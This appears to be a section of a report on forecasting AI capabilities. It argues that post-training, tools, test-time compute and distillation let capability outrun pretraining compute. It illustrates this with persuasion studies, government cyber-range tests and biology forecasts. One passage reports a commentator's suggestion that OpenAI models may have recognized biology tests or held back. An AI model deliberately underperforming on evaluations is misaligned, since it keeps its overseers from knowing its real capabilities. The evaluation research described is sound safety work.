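Search is one of several additions that can change what a model can do after pretraining. When pretraining ends, the developer knows the training compute, parameter count and number of tokens exactly. These figures stay the same when the developer later fine-tunes the model, trains it to reason, connects it to other software or decides how much computing it may use on each answer. Customers can make some of these changes too. If the developer publishes the parameters or someone steals them, anyone with a copy can make all of these changes, possibly years later.

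### Expressing an improvement as extra training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such techniques using a common unit. A five-point gain on a mathematics test and a five-point gain on a knowledge test may represent very different amounts of progress. The researchers therefore estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement, which they call the compute-equivalent gain:

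compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the training compute a model without the technique would need to reach the same score. Both figures are for a developer that splits its compute optimally between parameters and tokens.

In the running example, the developer's current model used 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and solved 55% of a set of software-security problems. Suppose the developer teaches it to use a program that analyzes code, and this has a compute-equivalent gain of five on that test. The model should then score as well as one trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the developer's fitted curve, ten times the compute multiplied the negative logarithm of the score by 0.65, so five times the compute multiplies it by about 0.74:

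0.598 × 0.74 = 0.44

e^−0.44 = 0.64

The score rises from 55% to 64%, about two-thirds of the way to the 68% forecast for the planned model. If the planned model benefits equally from the tool, it will score about 75%, and a perfect forecast of its score without the tool will be seven points too low. Davidson and colleagues found that the fine-tuning needed for such techniques typically used less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, which here would be less than 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. Training a new model with five times the pretraining compute would take at least 500 times as much compute as the fine-tuning.

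The researchers based their estimates on published results rather than their own experiments. They looked for cases where a model with the technique beat a larger model without it, so many of the estimates are lower bounds, and the researchers have little confidence in any single one. The values in the table are now mainly of historical interest because they come from GPT-3 and other models of its period.

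| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Same |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Agent software that plans, tries and revises (LATS) | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
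| Choosing the best of 100 solutions with a verifier | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned technical text | About 5 on science tests, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Same |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Same |
| Fine-tuning to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Same |

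The last row shows why a developer can't correct a forecast by multiplying compute by one number. The same fine-tuning improved performance as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute on one kind of task, and didn't improve it on others. The developer also can't simply multiply the gains from several techniques. Davidson and colleagues note that researchers have combined techniques successfully, but that it remains unclear how large the total improvement is and how it depends on model size.

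### What each method changes and what it costs

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters using a small, selected set of examples. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used examples of people following instructions, then trained the model to produce answers that a second model predicted people would prefer. Much of the improvement came from getting the model to use what it already knew more helpfully. Fine-tuning can also teach new material. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens to restore biology knowledge that a model lacked.

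Reinforcement learning for reasoning also changes the parameters, but the model learns from its own attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check. Training makes the reasoning behind successful attempts more likely. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh describes a common version in which the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. He says developers also need many examples from human experts in each field.

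Reinforcement learning gains little information for the computing it uses. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, even if the attempt was 10,000 tokens long, while pretraining corrects the model at every token. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* nonetheless credits reinforcement learning with dramatic improvements in hard mathematics and software engineering.

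Tools and agent software can improve a model without changing its parameters. A browser supplies facts the model never learned, a calculator removes arithmetic errors, and agent software lets the model divide a task among copies of itself, keep notes and try again after a failure. The benefit depends on the task. Toolformer, with 6.7 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 at factual questions, although GPT-3 used 20 times as much training compute. On another set of questions, the larger model it beat had used only seven times as much. Davidson and colleagues also cite a language model connected to robotic equipment for synthesizing chemicals. This addition matters for only a few tasks but could be dangerous in those.

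Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers. Spending more of it can mean longer reasoning or more attempts. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts and the user can recognize a correct solution, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

An attacker can often tell whether a software exploit has worked, and results on cyber tasks depend heavily on how many tokens the tester allows. Correct answers are harder to recognize in virology, where checking one may take weeks of laboratory work.

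This extra computing is expensive to provide to millions of users, but one person can afford it for an important question. A 10,000-token answer from the developer's 100-billion-parameter model takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. A hundred such answers take 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about one six-millionth of the compute used to train the model. A developer that tests only the settings it offers ordinary customers may therefore miss what a determined user can achieve.

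Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the developer's model writes 10 billion tokens of worked solutions, which takes 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on them takes another 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The two steps together use about 0.2% of the large model's training compute. The small model's training record would not include the 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the large model.

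Developers have a commercial reason to use large models to train smaller ones. In late 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* cited a claim by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but kept it back to generate training data and judge outputs for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so customers would pay a fifth as much per output token if the smaller model could do the same work.

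Outsiders can distill a model too, because they need only its answers. In *What I learned this week*, Dwarkesh puts the price of a trillion tokens from Claude Opus 4.6 at $25 million, though he says he is guessing how many tokens an imitator would need. Anthropic could make copying harder by hiding the model's reasoning, but he points out that the commands it runs on a customer's computer would still be visible.

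### Models that break the ordering by compute

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a very large model that many people found disappointing. GPT-5 followed that August. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the research organization Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, the first time a new main GPT model had not used far more than the last. Ranking the two by pretraining compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 ahead of GPT-5 in capability.

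Transformer attributes the break in the trend partly to a shortage of chips and partly to cheaper ways of improving performance. Epoch's Josh You estimates that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have continued the earlier trend, would have needed at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 processors. OpenAI also needed processors to serve customers and run experiments. The break therefore does not show that more pretraining had stopped improving performance. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

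Figures on loss separate pretraining from later work more clearly. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published the pretraining loss of the company's models on its internal code. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied in December. He set these losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives these values:

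| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but only the third-highest score. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Kaplan saw the same pattern in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-5 also fits the pattern. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-5 scores 150 and o3 about 147 on Epoch's own version of the index. The two versions' scores for o3 differ by a couple of points, much less than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5.

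The likely explanation is that OpenAI kept improving one pretrained model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o, and that post-training and reinforcement learning drove 18 months of gains. The nearly identical losses are consistent with this for o1 and o3. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator thezvi notes that loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He cautions that OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

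Kaplan also said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and many used much less. If so, Anthropic's recent models often used less compute than GPT-4.5, which Hackenburg and colleagues put at about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a 2025 study of persuasion. Anthropic's statement is a self-report without totals for individual models, and it is unclear from the news report whether the figures include reinforcement learning. The statement does fit an earlier account by the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Mollick said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

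Outside estimates can be much higher. A contributor to *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested about 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos, assuming that Anthropic ran 300 megawatts of chips for three months at 40% of their maximum speed. Kaplan's claim was about "most" models, so Mythos could be an exception, but the gap shows how uncertain outsiders can be about even the number that compute rules depend on.

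Better algorithms cause a similar problem within pretraining. Forecasters try to correct for them by using effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upward for improved methods. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year, a model trained two years later has four times the effective compute for the same number of operations. If the halving takes six months, it has 16 times as much. OpenAI attributes the steep fall in its models' loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, without separating the two. A forecaster who knew only the amount of compute could not tell how much of that fall to expect again.

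### Persuasion as a test of size against post-training

Persuasion is a useful misuse case because researchers can measure it directly and repeat the test with many models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

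To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave a set of openly available models the same fine-tuning on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The models had from half a billion to 405 billion parameters and ranged over more than four orders of magnitude in compute. The researchers then tested the effects of post-training and prompting separately.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, percentage points |
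|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, all models | +1.59 |
| Ten times the compute, same post-training | +1.83 |
| OpenAI's newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.50 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply, Llama 3.1 | +2.32 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, Llama 3.1 | +0.26, not statistically significant |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.29 |
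| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.43 |

Larger models moved opinions more when post-training stayed the same. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, however, ten times the compute added only an estimated 0.32 points, and the data were compatible with no effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, although the researchers believed the other two models used several times as much compute. These compute figures are outside estimates, because the companies have not published their own.

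The two versions of GPT-4o differ by 3.50 percentage points in persuasion, which allows a rough estimate of the compute-equivalent gain. At 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the difference corresponds to 2.2 tenfold increases, or about 160 times the compute. The 95% interval for the slope is 1.07 to 2.13 points, which gives a range of about 44 to 1,900 times. The multiple is large and uncertain because extra compute adds so little persuasion, so a forecaster would do better to use percentage points here. The planned model's tenfold increase in compute might add 1.6 to 1.8 points, and a user could add 2.3 by asking either model for more facts.

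Hackenburg and colleagues combined post-training with test-time compute to choose more persuasive replies. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o to predict how much a reply would shift a participant's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the older GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that people with little computing power could build very persuasive systems. That is plausible, but the fine-tuned GPT-4o learned from 56,283 conversations with real participants, and a small group would find that data harder to obtain than the computing power.

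Most of the methods that increased persuasion also led the models to make more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims also became less accurate. For example, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other prompts. Persuasion depended heavily on how many claims the model made in a conversation, so a developer that measured only general knowledge would miss this.

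*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people, which comes closer to measuring uplift. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 8.2 points further than ordinary crowd workers did. In a separate test with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

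Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken 95 seconds, while the models averaged 294 words and started almost instantly. When the researchers then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit did not change the models' training, but the drop was larger than the 3.2 points the 2025 study would predict from a hundredfold change in compute. The two studies used different models and control groups.

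Software that only tied with expert debaters would still be useful to a political campaign, because it can hold many conversations at once. How useful depends on whether people will talk to it. Participants in these experiments were paid for their time, and Hackenburg and colleagues warned in 2025 that voters may not want to sit through long, fact-filled political conversations. Their follow-up with one version of GPT-4o found that 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained after a month.

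### How far pretraining still limits the result

The main argument for continuing to track pretraining is that later techniques mostly draw out abilities that pretraining has already created, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models. The cybersecurity and mathematics abilities that he calls transformative came only after the loss fell below 0.8. On this view, a small model can improve a great deal after pretraining but will reach its limit sooner than a large one.

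The mechanics of reinforcement learning support him. Training can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes finds one. Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem. If its chance of success is one in 1,000, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one solution to learn from. If its chance is one in a million, it will probably find none:

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.1%

Better pretraining could raise the success rate from one in a million to one in 1,000, which would make reinforcement learning possible even if test scores barely changed. A developer can partly compensate for a low success rate by starting with easier problems or supplying expert solutions, at additional cost.

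Experiments support the same conclusion. Davidson and colleagues found that many techniques work only on sufficiently large models, and that step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more. In the persuasion study, larger models did better after identical post-training. Zhang and colleagues found that the best scores after post-training also rose with compute.

Before publishing the parameters of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI used its own advanced training methods to fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and cyber. The model still did not reach "High", the risk level below "Critical", in any of the three. This suggests that post-training can't make every model dangerous. The result is weaker evidence that compute sets the limit, because OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the model's training data, and missing knowledge could explain the biology result.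 OpenAI also tested only one model, with the techniques it had at the time.

At a given loss, models can still improve a lot before reaching any such limit. OpenAI raised the score of models with a loss of about 0.90 from 127 to 149, and the loss did not show when the gains would stop. GPT-4.5 does not contradict Pachocki's view, because OpenAI did not release a version with the reasoning training that o3 received. A fair test would apply the same post-training to models with different amounts of pretraining and measure the dangerous skill itself. The persuasion experiments did this with ordinary conversational fine-tuning, but not with large-scale reinforcement learning.

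Ansari (2026) overstates the evidence in *Beyond Training* by calling the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Compute can still limit what a model might eventually do, even if it does not predict which skills will appear. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could be sure in advance which abilities would emerge at which loss, and he does not know what to expect at the next loss level, around 0.7.

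Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer because later improvements are hard to predict. With this buffer, a developer strengthens protections before a model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. In the running example, suppose that level is 64% on the security test and the developer expects techniques worth a fivefold gain to appear while the model is in use. The developer would then need the stronger protections in place when the model scores 55%. A developer can't add protections to a model after publishing its parameters, so the buffer has to allow for every technique that people may invent while they still have copies.

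## Cyber capability: a general index on trend and a dangerous skill ahead of it

A safety buffer has to be at least as large as the progress a developer fails to foresee. Results from 2026 give a rough idea of how large that progress can be for one dangerous skill, cyber ability, because researchers tracked it and general ability over the same months. OpenAI's general scores stayed close to a straight line, while cyber results were well ahead of the trends government testers had estimated.

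### Forecasting the general score

The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates both how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so it can place models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind, and Ho discloses that Google DeepMind also funded the work. The index ranks Google's models along with those of other developers.

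Using data from September 1, 2026, Epoch AI fitted a line to the scores of 13 models, each the highest-scoring when it came out. The series starts in September 2024 with o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, and the line rises by 14 points a year. On September 3, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the line stood at 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval of 162.0 to 170.8 for the next leading model. Astra scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Over the 13 months since GPT-5 came out, the best score had risen by about 15 points a year.

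An error of less than one point is partly luck, because scores change a little as Epoch adds results. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161 in one of these analyses and 162 in the other. The interval is also almost nine points wide, which is more than seven months of progress at the current rate.

The trend has held only since reasoning models appeared. Models without reasoning training had improved by about 6 points a year, and a forecaster who extended their line to August 2025 would have predicted a score of about 138, 12 points below GPT-5's. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out, so reasoning may not be the whole explanation.

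A single score also hides differences between fields. Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version of the index but 164 on the software engineering version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 in software engineering, although its overall score is two points lower than Astra's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes work that lags behind index scores. Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

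### Measuring the length of cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government, sometimes before their release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains how it measures progress in four steps:

1. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set of self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.
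2. It tests each model on the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.
3. It works out the length of task that the model would complete 80% of the time, called its time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.
4. It fits an exponential curve to the best models over time, which gives the number of months the time horizon takes to double.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The time horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then substantially exceeded both trends. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and made it available only to selected organizations.

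A rough projection from 16 minutes at Claude Sonnet 4.5's release in late September 2025 gives about 27 minutes for early April 2026 at the slower rate and 40 at the faster one. But Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that AISI rates at eight hours or more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best cyber model of its time, so a proper forecast could have started higher, but even at the faster rate it would have had to start above three hours to reach eight by April.

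AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, so AISI could not tell at what task length the newest models would begin to fail. It had timed few people on the six longest tasks, and a different selection of long tasks might have been harder or easier for AI. AISI also said its curve is not a prediction.

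Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no one model determined the fit. But that narrow range doesn't account for a change in the trend itself, and the estimate had fallen from 8 months to 4.7 in a single winter.

The token limit keeps results comparable between years but understates what recent models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and the sixth on every attempt without it. If AISI removes the limit, the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

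### Cyber benchmarks on the same kind of scale

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is more comparable to the general index because it applies a modified version of the same method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Most of them measure exploit development, or turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5.

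GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on the general index when the trend stood at 160.1, so it was about a month behind. Its more powerful Pro version was about a month ahead. The release was therefore roughly on trend in general ability but ahead of trend in cyber ability.

Epoch's general series doesn't include Mythos Preview, so a similar comparison isn't possible, and some of the model's seven-month cyber lead may reflect a lead in general ability. On the general index, a seven-month lead would be about eight points, well outside the 90% prediction interval for that month, while a three-month lead like GPT-5.5's would have been inside it. Mythos Preview is therefore stronger evidence of a break in the cyber trend, although GPT-5.5 shows more clearly that cyber and general ability can diverge.

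Epoch's cyber index includes AISI's exercises and simulated networks, so the two organizations' findings are not independent. Its benchmarks differ in how much room they leave for improvement. Newer benchmarks showed a large gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in exploit development. Skeptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests, but Epoch found that some of those tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and that on others both models were close to the maximum score.

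### Simulated attacks on whole networks

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

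Mythos Preview's higher average comes largely from three complete runs, which account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it finished. The other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. A forecaster following the average would have seen a moderate improvement, while complete takeovers had risen from zero in ten attempts to three in ten.

A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts when AISI tested it, up from three for the earlier version. It was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. Chance could account for some of the increase on The Last Ones. Still, AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can noticeably change its estimate of what leading models can do, so a developer can't rely on tests of an early version.

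Larger token budgets helped every time. Models kept making progress on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. Recent models benefited most from the extra tokens. A comparison at a small budget can therefore understate the gap between a new model and an old one.

These ranges had no active defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to success. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models in its title solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

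GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. With AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, both models would almost certainly have failed, and the test would have shown no difference between them and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The results need qualifying because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff to respond. AISI also had to turn off one standard security feature, and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The network was small and lacked the cloud services that most organizations use. Real networks may be easier to attack in some ways, because they often contain old and neglected systems. The UK's National Cyber Security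 Centre (NCSC) responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But its deputy technology chief, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization or evade a capable security team.

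By December, AISI had become less cautious about the trend. It said there was no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow down, and called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). But a lack of evidence for a slowdown is weaker support for a faster trend than a measurement would be, and success on a single cyber range isn't enough to calculate a new doubling time.

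### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity on February 5, 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. Astra's "Critical" designation followed on September 1, just under seven months later. These levels are judgments about what a model might enable, and no unit measures the distance between them, so the two dates can't give a rate of progress. OpenAI may also have applied the "High" label early. Still, its models went from "High" to "Critical" while their general scores stayed near the trend.

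| OpenAI model | Release in 2026 | General score | Trend on that date | Cyber result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 5 | 156.2 | 157.1 | First treated as "High" |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | 158.7 | 160.1 | About three months ahead of Epoch's cyber trend |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 161.1 | 163.1 | Solved Zero Energy in no attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | 166 | 165.3 | First confirmed as "Critical"; solved Zero Energy in every completed run |

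All four general scores are within about two points of the line. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differ by four or five points, or about four months of ordinary progress, yet GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run that finished. Because completion is scored all-or-nothing, GPT-5.6 Sol's underlying skills may not have been far behind. But a developer looking only at the general scores would have had no reason to expect such different outcomes.

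In November, OpenAI rated two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, "Critical" for cyber and "High" for biology and chemistry. Only GPT-6.2 Astra reached "High" for the ability to improve AI systems. OpenAI called them its most capable released models for cyber tasks, but thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that results on some biology tests had slipped slightly. He says the models may have recognized the tests or held back. If the drop is real, cyber capability rose while some biology capability fell in the same release.

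### Where Mythos Preview's skills came from

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The article attributes the model's cyber skills to training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behavior. The general training text may still have contained security material, and programming exercises may have involved finding and fixing bugs.

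If the account is right, a developer trying to anticipate these skills would have had to consider what better coding, longer reasoning and more independent work could make possible together, because checking its training plan for cyber exercises would not have revealed them.

No one seems to have published a forecast of Mythos Preview's cyber skills before Anthropic announced them. AISI's doubling times came closest, but its February estimate of 4.7 months was internal at the time, and the model outperformed that trend.

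The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that nobody had initially expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*. Models solved it the first time AISI used it. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, had been available since early September, so the capability probably existed almost four months before the start of 2027. The error in this informal expectation is small, but the range's builders knew the test and the recent models better than most forecasters would.

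### Smaller models and the same software flaws

The startup AISLE tested models on the software flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, and claims that even some small, openly available models can recognize several of them. Epoch cites this as evidence that AI was already good at finding software vulnerabilities before Mythos Preview.

The result weakens the link between model size and skill at finding flaws, because a developer that screened models by parameter count would have ignored these small models. It is less informative about a full search, since recognizing a flaw that is known to be there is easier than finding it among millions of lines of mostly sound code.

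Suppose a program has 100,000 sections of code and ten serious flaws. A small model finds eight of the flaws but also raises false alarms on 1% of the sound sections, or about 1,000 of them, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A larger model also finds eight but raises false alarms on only 0.01% of the sound sections, or about ten, so almost half of its alarms are real. Its user has about 18 alarms to check instead of about 1,000.

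Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery may be largely of this kind. Epoch found that it raised fewer false alarms and judged the severity of flaws better than earlier models, partly because it could confirm a flaw by building a working exploit. Evidence that it finds many more flaws is harder to interpret. Publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities across 21 notable organizations were 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was then offering up to $100 million in credits to organizations that used Mythos Preview to secure their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget.

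The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had reportedly scanned it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview checked it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools, though curl may have had few flaws left to find. In November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that another model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already used Mythos Preview on its software, so earlier searches had evidently missed some flaws.

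None of this shows that a small model can develop exploits as well as Mythos Preview can, and Epoch found the clearest jump in exploit development. An attacker needs both skills, so size may matter little for one part of an attack and a great deal for another. A single estimate of "cyber capability" based on compute would obscure this difference.

### Was it just coding skill?

One could object that none of this should have been a surprise, because cyber skill is mostly coding skill and coding was visibly improving. This is a narrower version of the argument that a general factor makes dangerous skills predictable. Anthropic's reported account of where Mythos Preview's skills came from supports the objection, as do measurements by METR, a non-profit that tracks the length of software tasks AI can complete. AISI calculates from METR's results that the time horizon for software tasks has doubled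 every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months for cyber tasks.

The objection is right about the direction. A developer whose models are getting better at programming and at working alone for hours should expect them to get better at attacking software, even if it never trains them to. Developers therefore have good reason to schedule cyber tests for any strong coding model.

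Coding skill explains the size and timing of the gain less convincingly. Projecting Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon of 16 minutes forward to April 2026 gives about 45 minutes at METR's software rate and about 40 minutes at AISI's cyber rate. A forecaster who treated cyber as a branch of coding would therefore have been almost as surprised by Mythos Preview as one who used the cyber trend. Coding skill also does not explain why exploit development improved so clearly while the gain in discovery was uncertain, since both depend on understanding code.

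AISI expects to test leading models from other companies, which may soon provide a sharper test of whether cyber skill is mostly coding skill. If it is, Claude Fable 5.1 should also solve Zero Energy, given the same budget and with its safeguards off, because it outscores GPT-6 Astra by three points in software engineering.

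## From test scores to misuse risk: the record in biology

On a cyber range, the model carries out the attack itself, so the test comes fairly close to measuring harm. In biology, a person has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, so a developer that knows a model's virology score still has to estimate how much the model would help that person. Models matched top virologists on a test years earlier than forecasters expected, but forecasters then greatly overestimated how much such models would help novices in a laboratory.

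### A virology milestone that came early

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions about carrying out laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. An image is needed to answer 172 of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a score for only the other 107, so its result is not comparable with a score on the whole test.

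The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Most participants expected AI to outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) only after 2030.

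The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, to compare models with the teams. They found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team in April 2025. Most participants had expected this to take at least five years, but it happened within months of the survey. The model also outperformed 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one researcher published by METR (2026).

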